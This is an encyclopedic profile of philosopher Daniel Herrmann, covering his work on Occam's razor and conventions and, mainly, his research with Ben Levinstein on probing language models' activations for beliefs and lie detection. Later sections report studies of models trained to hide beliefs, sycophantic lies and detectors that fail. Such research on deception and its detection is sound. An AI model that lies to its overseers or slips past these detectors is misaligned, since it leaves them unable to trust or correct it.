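# Daniel A. Herrmann: his career in formal epistemology and his work on belief in language models

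## Training, posts and early work, to 2023

Daniel A. Herrmann is a decision theorist and formal epistemologist, and an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). Formal epistemology uses mathematical tools, chiefly probability theory, to study belief and evidence. Since 2023 he and Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, have examined attempts to determine what a language model believes from its internal states. A successful method would be a kind of lie detector, showing when a model's output contradicts what the model internally represents as true. People who work on AI safety want one because a capable system might mislead its overseers.

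### Education and posts

Herrmann studied for his doctorate at the University of California, Irvine. He was there by 2018, the year of his abstract *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* for the Philosophy of Science Association's meeting. An abstract for the association's 2022 meeting still lists Irvine as his affiliation. His department, doctorate year, dissertation title and advisers remain unconfirmed.

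Herrmann began writing about AI while still at Irvine. His short biography on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, mentions a fellowship at PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from fields such as philosophy and biology into AI safety. It gives no year, but summer 2022 is most likely, since his first two posts on AI date from 30 June and 5 August 2022. PIBBSS was growing at the time. *April 2023*, a payout report from the Long-Term Future Fund (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $180,200 in June 2022 for extra PIBBSS fellows and a local residency. The fund, which pays for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, also gave Herrmann his own grant, but its amount, date and purpose are unconfirmed.

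From Irvine, Herrmann went to the University of Groningen in the Netherlands as a postdoctoral researcher under Jan-Willem Romeijn, a professor of philosophy of science who works on probability and scientific method. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) awarded Romeijn a €1.5 million Vici grant in March 2022, according to the University of Groningen's *Vici grants for three UG researchers* (2022). The grant funds "Gold Rush in the Data Mine", a project on the use of data science in psychiatry and psychology, which Romeijn started in 2023 and expects to continue until 2030. An advertisement for up to two postdocs on the project closed on 21 June 2023 (AcademicTransfer, *Postdoc positions on Gold Rush in the Data Mine*, 2023). If Herrmann got his post through that advertisement, he started in the second half of 2023 at the earliest.

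Romeijn reports that Herrmann accepted the position at UNC in 2025. The month he started is also unconfirmed. Some pages, including an older copy of his forum biography, still describe him as a postdoc at Groningen.

### Credence, coherence and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. According to 3:16 AM's *Credence*, the idea of partial belief appears in Locke and Hume, and its formal study began in the seventeenth century, when Fermat and Pascal studied the mathematics of gambling.

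Suppose Anna's credence that it will rain today is 0.3. Her credences are probabilistically coherent if they satisfy the axioms of probability, which require her credence that it will not rain to be 0.7. One standard argument for coherence uses bets. If Anna's two credences were 0.3 and 0.8, she would think 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 80 cents a fair price for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Together the tickets would cost her $1.10 and pay back $1 whether or not it rained.

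Credences also guide choices. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is from Anna's point of view. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 8 in any weather, walking without one on a dry day has 10, and getting soaked has 0. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 8, and leaving it at home has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so Anna should take it. The two options tie when her credence in rain is 0.2.

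The calculation also works in reverse. If Anna is rational, someone who knows her utilities and sees her leave the umbrella behind can infer that her credence in rain is at most 0.2. Since Frank Ramsey's work in the 1920s, many decision theorists have held that a number counts as a credence because of this link to choice.

### Does learning theory support simple hypotheses?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, but it is hard to explain why they should be more likely to be accurate. Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), published in *Philosophy of Science*, challenges an explanation from computer science.

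That answer comes from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives randomly chosen examples with the right answers and picks a hypothesis that fits them all. The hypothesis is approximately correct if its error rate on new cases from the same source is at most some small number ε. The method is probably approximately correct if it yields such a hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is also small.

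The basic calculation is short. A bad hypothesis, one with an error rate above ε, fits any single random example with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m. If the learner picks from a list of N hypotheses, the chance that some bad one fits every example is at most N(1 − ε)^m. That chance is no greater than δ whenever

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

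Simplicity matters because it limits N, the number of hypotheses the learner chooses from. Each hypothesis can be written as a string of zeros and ones, and it counts as simple if the string is short. There are 1,024 strings of ten digits and more than a million of twenty. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a learner needs 100 examples to choose among the ten-digit strings and 169 to choose among the twenty-digit ones. So a learner who sticks to short hypotheses gets the same guarantee from less data. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved the original theorem of this family in 1987, and Herrmann notes that other writers still often reproduce and cite it.

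Herrmann accepts the theorem but objects to the philosophical reading of it. He proves a very similar theorem which, read the same way, would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor" that favours the more complex hypothesis. Such a result is possible because N in the formula above is only the number of hypotheses. A learner who settles in advance on 1,024 hypotheses of a million digits each also needs just 100 examples. The guarantee comes from having a short list before the data arrive, and a list of complicated hypotheses can be as short as a list of simple ones. Since the same reading would support both Occam's razor and its opposite, it supports neither, and Herrmann concludes that the mathematics does not support the razor.

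Two Oxford physicists, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), argue in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that Herrmann left out key elements of what makes something an Occam algorithm, and that no Anti-Occam algorithm is possible once these are included. Yet they present Occam algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical methods, not as a failed epistemic justification of the razor. So even if they are right about the algorithms, they do not restore the claim Herrmann set out to refute, that the theorem gives a reason to think simpler hypotheses are more accurate.

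Sterkenburg (2023), who thanks both Herrmann and Romeijn for discussion, gives a more moderate defence of simplicity in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. Sterkenburg argues that a simpler *class* of hypotheses is a better means to the end of learning because it comes with better learning guarantees. These guarantee only that the result will be close to the best hypothesis in the class, which may itself be poor. Prior knowledge of the subject therefore limits how far one should push towards simplicity. Much of this is compatible with Herrmann's point, since a list of 1,024 extremely long hypotheses is still a simple class in the sense that matters for the guarantee.

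### Signals and conventions

Most of Herrmann's other early papers are about how a convention can arise without anyone planning it. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), this tradition treats conventions as arbitrary solutions to coordination problems in groups, and much of the research is about how groups reach them through learning and cultural evolution. Driving on the right, for example, works as well as driving on the left, provided everyone does the same.

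Herrmann wrote "Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions" with Brian Skyrms, the Irvine philosopher who did much to build this field. PhilPeople dates its journal issue to 2025. In a correlated convention, people let an outside event coordinate them, as drivers do with a traffic light. Herrmann wrote two other papers with Jacob VanDrunen, which PhilSci Archive's list of his papers dates to 2022 and 2023. The earlier one, "Sifting the Signal from the Noise", is about agents who must first learn which feature of their surroundings is the signal. The later one, "Naturalizing Natural Salience", on which VanDrunen is first author, starts from a standard model that David Lewis introduced and Skyrms developed.

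In the simplest version of that model, a sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two acts. Both players score a point if the act suits the state. They can score every time if the first signal stands for the first state and the second for the second, or the other way round, and the game favours neither arrangement. If the players begin at random and tend to repeat whatever scored, early luck tips them towards one of the two, and the signals acquire a meaning without anyone choosing it.

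VanDrunen and Herrmann ask what changes when one arrangement has "natural salience", meaning that it stands out to the players as uniquely attractive. In their two models, salience helps players learn more successful conventions in some contexts and hinders them in others. Having no salience can therefore be better than having some, contrary to the usual assumption that a lack of it is the worst case. Salience could do harm, for example, if one signal were so striking that the sender used it in both states. The receiver would then learn nothing from the signal and, if the states were equally likely, would be right only half the time.

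His University of Groningen staff page also lists a paper on "prediction with expert advice", a machine-learning framework in which a forecaster weights several experts by their past record to predict nearly as well in the long run as the best expert. Herrmann applies it to the old problem of how a non-expert should use what experts tell them.

### First work on AI, summer 2022

Herrmann's first post on AI, "Formal Philosophy and Alignment Possible Projects", described possible ways for formal philosophers to contribute to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. "Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization", which followed five weeks later, tries to connect two ways of describing a system that acts with a purpose. Expected utility theory describes an agent by its credences and utilities. Researchers who talk about optimization usually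 describe the system from outside, by its tendency to steer the world into a small set of outcomes.

In the discussion under the post, Herrmann explains a puzzle that he and his collaborators had found in the word "small". On a common view, an optimizer is something with a high probability of hitting a narrow target. A robot that reliably puts a ball into a certain hole seems to hit a narrow target, because the ball could have ended up in many other places. But if "narrow" means "unlikely to happen", the target is not narrow, because with the robot in the room the ball will almost certainly end up in the hole.

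Measuring narrowness by size instead of probability can give different answers depending on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose a machine makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and the target is a cube with sides of half a metre or less. The target takes up half of the range when measured by side length but an eighth when measured by volume.

A reader proposed measuring an optimizer's strength by how little one learns from seeing the end state, since a stronger optimizer makes that state easier to predict. The natural tool for this is entropy, which measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. Herrmann replied that the problem returns when the possibilities form a continuum. The usual extension of entropy to that case, differential entropy, can be negative, and its value changes with the coordinates. If a ball is equally likely to stop anywhere along half a metre of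 track, the differential entropy of its position is −1 bit in metres and about 5.6 bits in centimetres. Relative entropy avoids this, but it requires choosing an underlying measure to compare against, which is again a choice about how to describe the space.

Another possible solution is to ask how likely the target would be if the agent were absent. Herrmann had some sympathy with this, at least where the agent's presence is uncertain, since the probabilities given its absence are then well defined. In other cases someone has to specify what the world would be like without the agent, and there is no obvious principled way to do so. He also doubted that the approach gives a definition of an optimizing system, because the target is no longer improbable given that the optimizer is present, and by that standard it no longer counts as an optimizer.

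The diagnosis resembles the one in the Occam paper. People credit an intuitive notion, such as simplicity or narrowness, with results that come from an earlier choice of which hypotheses to list or how to measure outcomes.

### Levinstein, and why ask what a model believes

Levinstein came to AI from a similar background. He held postdoctoral posts at Oxford, Bristol and Rutgers before Illinois, and his earlier work is on credence and rational choice. PhilPeople lists a 2019 paper on imprecise credences and "Cheating Death in Damascus" (2020), which presents counterexamples to the two leading theories of rational action and offers a third, functional decision theory. In this theory, agents reason about the output of their own decision procedure instead of about a single physical act.

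A Mellon Foundation grant then gave Levinstein time to learn computer science. Winans (2022), in *Studying the decisions of artificial intelligence*, reports that he planned to work with computer scientists at Illinois and to visit a laboratory for cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon. Levinstein told her that people often have "justified faith" in a computer's decision without being able to explain it. His grant proposal used the example of COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate an offender's risk of committing another crime. A 2016 report found that COMPAS systematically rated Black Americans as more likely to reoffend than similar white Americans. The program did not explicitly use race, but it used factors that correlate with race. Levinstein concluded that one cannot judge whether such a system is fair without knowing how it works inside.

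How he and Herrmann came to work together is unclear. Their first joint paper, "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models", appeared in summer 2023. "Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" followed in *Minds and Machines*, and PhilPeople dates it to 2024.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers often train it further to answer and act usefully. The model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the text (Herrmann and Levinstein also call it an embedding). The model derives a probability for every possible next piece from the last layer. These probabilities are not straightforwardly credences about the world, because a model may give a high probability to a false sentence that people often write, or to one that fits a fairy tale it is continuing.

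Researchers who want to know what the model itself represents as true therefore look at its activations. They usually use a probe, a small separate model that takes activations as input and estimates some property of the text, such as whether it is true. In the simplest case, they record the activations for sentences they already know to be true or false, then train the probe to tell the two apart.

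In late 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a probe that needs no such labels. Bergal and colleagues describe it as looking for a direction in activation space that represents truth, under the constraint that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. Thomas Larsen, who assessed a $167,480 grant to a team that wanted to extend the method, thought the work might lead to slightly better monitoring of AI systems. He did not expect it to solve the underlying problem, because he thought the detector would fail if developers trained a model against it.

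Anna's 0.3 and 0.7 satisfy the same constraint, so the proposal applied a principle of formal epistemology to a neural network. Someone trained in that subject would also know that numbers can satisfy the constraint without being credences. If 30 per cent of the balls in an urn are red, the proportions of red and non-red balls sum to 1, but they are not anyone's beliefs. Herrmann later pointed to a similar distinction in Hugh Everett's account of quantum mechanics, where a physical quantity obeys the mathematics of probability without being the kind of probability that guides an agent's actions. Anna's 0.3 is a credence partly because it leads her to pick up the umbrella. Whether the numbers from a probe play a comparable role in a language model is a further question, and in 2023 it was not yet clear that existing probes could even reliably tell true sentences from false ones.

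## The 2023 tests of lie detectors for language models

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, a preprint released on 30 June 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two kinds of probe: one that learns from labelled sentences, and Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the label-free method of Burns and colleagues. Neither could handle the word "not". In the later version for *Philosophical Studies*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) first answer the argument that language models cannot have beliefs because they only predict text, then turn to the experiments.

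Levinstein and Herrmann ran both tests on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 60 layers and 33 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Newer models replaced it long ago, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current systems. They gave the model true and false sentences and checked whether a probe could sort them using only the model's activations. The model itself never lies in these tests, but a lie detector of this kind must at least be able to sort sentences this way.

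### Probes trained on labelled sentences

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had proposed the labelled method earlier in 2023. They compiled 6,084 sentences, about half of them true, on animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. One of the false sentences is "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." Their probes were small neural networks that output a number from 0 to 1, which was meant as the model's probability that the sentence is true. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to see whether it detected truth in general or only something specific to the subjects in its training data. The probes did fairly well on OPT 6.7b, another Meta model.

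Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for LLaMA 30b and added 10,000 sentences about capitals. They used the activation at the last word because a model of this type processes text from left to right, so only the activation at the end can reflect the whole sentence. They trained ten probes for each subject at each of three late layers and kept the best of each ten. These probes also did well on subjects left out of their training, with 81 to 83 per cent accuracy on scientific facts.

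Then they negated the test sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Negation is a natural first check for a formal epistemologist, because coherent credences in a sentence and its negation must add up to 1. About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Test sentences | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
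| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, with other negations in training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies, with other negations in training | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

The probes scored 37 to 41 per cent on negated facts, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong on every statement it had judged correctly before negation, and would score about 18 per cent. The negation therefore did change these probes' outputs, but not enough to bring their accuracy up to chance.

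For the third row of the table, Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the original sentences, including the scientific facts, plus 550 labelled negations about companies. The training data therefore included the affirmative versions of test sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", but the probes still classified only 53 to 60 per cent of the test sentences correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences, rather than a representation of truth.

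The numbers support that conclusion for these probes, but they are weaker evidence that LLaMA 30b had no such representation. The 550 negations made up only about 3 per cent of the training sentences, so a probe could handle them badly and still do well in training. The choice of layers may also have lowered the probes' accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann took all their activations from the last nine of the model's sixty layers, whereas von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that probes usually work best in the middle of a model.

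### Contrast-Consistent Search

CCS works with pairs, each made up of a sentence and its negation. Call the probe's output for the sentence p and its output for the negation q. Training adjusts the probe to make the following penalty, or loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = (1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The term (1 − p − q)² penalises incoherence, since p and q should sum to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would avoid this penalty, so the term min(p, q)² adds another unless p or q is close to 0.

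Suppose the probe outputs 0.6 and 0.4. Because these sum to 1, the loss is just the square of the smaller output, 0.4² = 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce it to 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards the extremes, even if the model's credence in the sentence is exactly 0.6. At best, CCS can show which of the two sentences a model accepts, but not how confident it is. Decision theorists use penalties called strictly proper scoring rules, which would reward an output of 0.6 in this case, but these compare the output with the truth and so need the labels that CCS does without.

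The formula does not depend on which sentence is true. A probe that swapped p and q would have the same loss, so researchers have to decide afterwards which end of the scale means "true". They choose the reading that gives the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe cannot score below 50 per cent.

Burns and colleagues' probes were often more than 80 per cent accurate. They were also slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, which suggested that a model might represent a sentence as true while labelling it false. But accuracy was 62.1 per cent on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as LLaMA and the GPT series.

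Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on the scientific facts, the company sentences and their negations. The loss was very low, between 0.003 and 0.013 in their tabulated results, but accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent. Most of the probes had learned to spot negation. A probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it has a loss of zero. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and in layer 56 the averages were 0.990 and 0.012. A probe that tracked truth would have averaged about 0.5 on both, since half the sentences of each kind were true. In layer 52 the probe reached a low loss in some other way, and its accuracy was 50.2 per cent.

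Burns and colleagues had foreseen this shortcut and adjusted the activations so that affirmative and negated sentences had the same average and spread, which should have stopped the probe from separating them by grammar. Levinstein and Herrmann made the same adjustment and it didn't help, though they agree that a more sophisticated one might. Their test wasn't an exact repeat, because Burns and colleagues had mostly used longer texts, such as film reviews preceded by a statement that the review is positive or negative. The higher scores Burns and colleagues reported may well be right for those texts, but a method based on consistency under negation ought to work on plain negated sentences too.

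### Why better training might not be enough

Levinstein and Herrmann expected that training probes on more negated statements would improve them, but doubted that this would produce a lie detector. Their reasons for doubt aren't specific to LLaMA 30b.

Training a probe with labels requires knowing the right labels. This excludes sentences like "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices", and leaves mostly plain facts that people agree on. Almost every true sentence of that kind is also commonly believed, so a probe for "true" and a probe for "true and commonly believed" would get the same score. The two would differ on questions where common opinion is wrong or people don't yet know the answer, which are the questions where one would most like to consult the model's beliefs. Bad labels could even favour the wrong property. Azaria and Mitchell's data include the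 statement that humans have five senses, which most people believe but which isn't clearly true.

CCS avoids this restriction, since it can use sentences that nobody knows how to label. But coherence does not single out truth either. For any claim x and any property P that x may have,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1,

because exactly one of the two must be the case. Let P be "commonly believed". A probe could give a sentence the probability that it is true and commonly believed, and give its negation the probability that the original sentence is false or not commonly believed. Its outputs would always sum to 1, yet it would not be measuring truth.

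To exploit this identity, a probe has to treat the two sentences of a pair differently, and the experiment shows that probes can distinguish them. A probe for majority opinion doesn't need the identity, because where most people have a view, they accept one sentence of the pair and reject the other. It could therefore output 1 and 0 and have a loss of zero, even where the majority is mistaken. The loss thus doesn't favor truth over majority opinion, though this doesn't show that a probe will find majority opinion. Which feature a probe finds depends on which is easiest to read from the activations, and in LLaMA 30b that was usually negation.

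A further problem is that a probe's outputs may be accurate without being the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what his uncle, who is always wrong, expects. The nephew's forecasts are excellent and rest entirely on what the uncle tells him, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own bad predictions. Training similarly rewards a probe for its own accuracy, so the probe may turn information in the activations into accurate outputs even if the model does not use that information. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt a condition from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that the system must use the representation in doing its task.

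### The reply on negation

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain the failure on negated sentences and offer a remedy, citing Levinstein and Herrmann's result as the problem to solve. In models from the Gemma and LLaMA families, they found that true and false sentences separate along two directions in activation space. (A direction amounts to a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation.) The general truth direction gives higher values to true sentences of all kinds. The other direction depends on polarity, or whether the sentence contains a negation, and gives higher values to true affirmative sentences and false negated ones.

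To simplify, suppose each direction gives either +1 or −1. A true affirmative sentence gets +1 on both directions and a false one gets −1, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences may rely on any mixture of the two. But a true negated sentence gets +1 on the general direction and −1 on the polarity-dependent one. If the probe weights them equally, they cancel out and the probe does no better than chance. If it relies more on the polarity-dependent direction, it labels true negated sentences false and false ones true, which would explain scores of 37 per cent.

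The remedy is to train on both kinds of sentence and keep only the general direction. A summary of *Truth is Universal* reports 94 per cent accuracy on simple sentences and 95 per cent in scenarios where the model itself had lied, compared with 73 per cent for CCS in those scenarios. The conference abstract by Bürger and colleagues gives only 82 per cent for such lies. Even with this remedy, a probe might still be detecting something closely correlated with truth instead of truth itself. Bürger conceded in discussion that the general direction might be a combination of other features, and that only many more tests on unfamiliar kinds of text could give confidence that it isn't.

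Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, also challenge earlier interpretations of such failures. If a probe trained on one kind of sentence fails on another, there may still be a general truth direction that training missed. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

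Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four. They almost completely failed, scoring about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to a science question after a user who claims expertise suggests a different one. Yet a probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. This is good evidence against inferring that no general direction exists. But anyone who wants to use a lie detector would need examples of each kind of lie in advance.

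### Role-play and misleading truths

Bürger also co-wrote *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, which gives the most direct evidence for Levinstein and Herrmann's worry about properties that usually accompany truth. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on cases that separate truth from one of these properties.

One of these accompanying properties is obedience to instructions. They gave the model a sum, such as 7 + 6, with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets, and compared "(13)", a correct answer in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", a wrong answer in the right ones. A probe trained on affirmative and negated sentences, as in *Truth is Universal* but adapted to chat, had an AUROC of 0.105 on Llama 3.3 70B, meaning that it ranked the obedient wrong answer higher about nine times in ten. All but one of the other earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the exception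 tended to rank false answers above true ones on some of the other tests.

They also collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from the model playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It isn't obvious that a model in character is lying, but von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, arguing that a falsehood can harm users whatever the reason for it. Most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama, but could have done so by detecting the instruction to play a character. When both the true and the false answer followed that instruction, some scored much lower. One probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

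Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe with added examples that included instructions to give a wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on the harder role-play test. Researchers can therefore address the 2023 objection by finding a property that tends to accompany truth and adding training data that separates the two. But nobody has a complete list of these properties. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the tests for the known ones almost perfectly and still scored only 0.17 on role-play, so some other property must have caused its errors.

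A perfect truth probe would still miss deception that uses true statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, describes the American case of Mr Bronston, who was asked in a hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had had one for about six months, but did not mention his own.

Berger wrote an honest, a false and a misleading but true answer to each of 97 questions. For example, a misleading answer to the question of what a hippopotamus eats could be that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Two of the three small models tested could pick out the misleading answers on request, at least after seeing two examples. Probes trained on isolated sentences flagged 79 to 84 per cent of the lies but only 47 to 57 per cent of the misleading truths. Probes trained on short dialogues flagged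 64 to 83 per cent of the misleading truths. Berger suggests that these probes may have picked up something about deceptiveness as well as truth. But some of the misleading answers don't address the question, and the probes may also have been responding to that.

### Models trained to lie

Most of these tests use lies that someone told the model to produce. Overseers would care more about a model that has acquired a hidden aim in training and conceals it. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the British government's AI Security Institute try to get closer to that case.

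Cooney and colleagues first had to make sure that their models were lying. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may just repeat the phrase automatically. They looked at seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They therefore trained 13 new models from two Qwen models. To check for the hidden belief, they kept only responses in which it clearly appeared in the model's written reasoning. One of the 13 believes that its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks.

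They first tested four detectors on 31 openly available models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that they had prompted to lie about trivia. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. They then tested the detectors on the 13 models trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. A standard activation probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the models trained to lie, and the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The method from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), which asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.50.

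Another language model that read the liars' written reasoning did best, at 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had selected for beliefs that show up in the reasoning, which favours such a judge. They acknowledge a circularity, since proving that a model is lying already requires some way to detect what it believes. The standard probe's AUROC was still 0.75, so the fall in the probes' scores is partly a matter of where to set the threshold for an alarm. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors could plausibly help as one auditing tool among several, but that high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs are far out of reach. The title of the 2023 paper therefore still holds if a lie detector must support such claims.

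The most recent results, in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, November 2026), agree. The paper tested detectors on models that deny knowing the answer to a dangerous question, where a lie and an honest reply can have the same wording, "I do not know the answer." Detectors built by contrasting honest and deceptive role-play mostly responded to the wording. A direction built from questions the model could and could not answer separated the identical replies clearly in two models, narrowly in a third and not in the fourth. None of the six detectors caught half of the lies in any model at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest answers.

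Dingeto (2026) got better results in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* on the narrower task of identifying the answer a model is withholding. In eight models told to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, a readout from the activations identified the correct option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. For questions the models could not answer in the first place, the figure was 0.28 to 0.40. The method needs a list of candidate answers, so it does not extend to open-ended reasoning.

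Dingeto also has some evidence that the model uses what the readout finds. Adding the relevant direction to the activations for a wrong option led one model to choose that option 19 per cent of the time, against 0.5 per cent for random directions. Ying and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their general truth direction, which made the model's answers slightly worse, whereas directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. The signal most useful for a general lie detector may therefore be one that the model does not rely on.

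## Whether language models have beliefs: the argument and the four criteria, 2023 to 2026

A lie detector for language models only makes sense if the models have beliefs that their words can contradict. Some critics think language models cannot have beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues, who called them "stochastic parrots" in 2021, argued that a language model strings words together using statistics about how words combine, without any model of the world. In 2022 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. In his view, it contains knowledge only in the way an encyclopedia does, and makes no judgements about what is true.

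### Predicting words and tracking truth

In their 2023 paper, Levinstein and Herrmann replied that this argument confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still has beliefs about how companies will perform, because those beliefs help her make money. In expected utility theory, every agent's credences serve only to help it choose. A model trained to predict text might likewise keep track of what is true because this improves its predictions.

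The reply shows only that language models could have beliefs. Keeping track of the truth isn't always worthwhile. Philosophers such as Peter Godfrey-Smith and Elliott Sober have modelled when an organism should learn about its surroundings and act on what it learns. A fixed response can do better if learning takes a lot of resources and the surroundings rarely change. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore call the question of belief in language models "largely an empirical matter".

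Levinstein and Herrmann also left part of the critics' argument unanswered. A state inside the model could help to predict words without representing anything beyond the text. They suggested studying the model's latent variables, the unobserved quantities it uses to make predictions. For example, someone predicting coin tosses sees only heads and tails but may rely on an estimate of the coin's bias. Researchers would have to find out which latent variables a language model uses and whether any of them can be true or false of the world.

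Levinstein returned to this question with Goldstein instead of Herrmann. Their *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) argues that language models do represent the world. One of its main examples is a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Probes of the model's activations identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Later work suggested that the model's moves come from thousands of separate rules instead of a few simple principles, which Goldstein and Levinstein concede may make it less like a mind.

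They also answer the objection that words mean nothing to a system that has never perceived what they refer to. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes the model's activations, so a long causal chain connects cats to the model. Many newer models also process images. These points weaken the objection but don't settle what a model's internal states refer to, and Herrmann sets the issue aside in his own work with Levinstein.

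### Why look inside the model

If whether language models have beliefs is an empirical question, researchers need to know what would count as finding one. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which appeared in *Minds and Machines* in 2025.

Decision theorists usually infer beliefs from choices, as in the case of Anna's umbrella. They can also pay people for accurate forecasts. Under the Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster who announces a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her credence is p, her expected payment is

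1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²,

which is highest when x = p. With a credence of 0.7 she expects 79 cents if she announces 0.7 and only 70 cents if she announces 1, so honesty pays.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither method works on language models. A model can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would want to. They also thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, since models in 2024 produced only text and did no long-term planning. But researchers studying a model, unlike psychologists studying a person, can read every activation, change any of them to see what happens, and start again with the model's memory wiped.

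They therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and that the model uses to generate text. They acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require one. People successfully attributed beliefs to one another long before brain scans existed. They require such a representation in models because the available evidence is different.

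The four criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can satisfy each to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it satisfies them, the more useful it is to call it belief-like.

### Accuracy and coherence

Accuracy requires the beliefs that a probe reads off to be mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. If the probe reads off credences, they should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule. Beliefs are attributed to a model partly to explain why it performs so well, and true beliefs would help explain that. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly argued that someone interpreting an unknown language has to assume its speakers are right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, in order to begin connecting their words to the world.

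One could instead require only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. Developers choose the training text and could fill it with falsehoods, and a model that believed them would still have beliefs, though false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein see the appeal of this standard, but reasonableness is harder to test than truth and explains success less well. They allow that it may be the better standard for models trained on specially prepared data.

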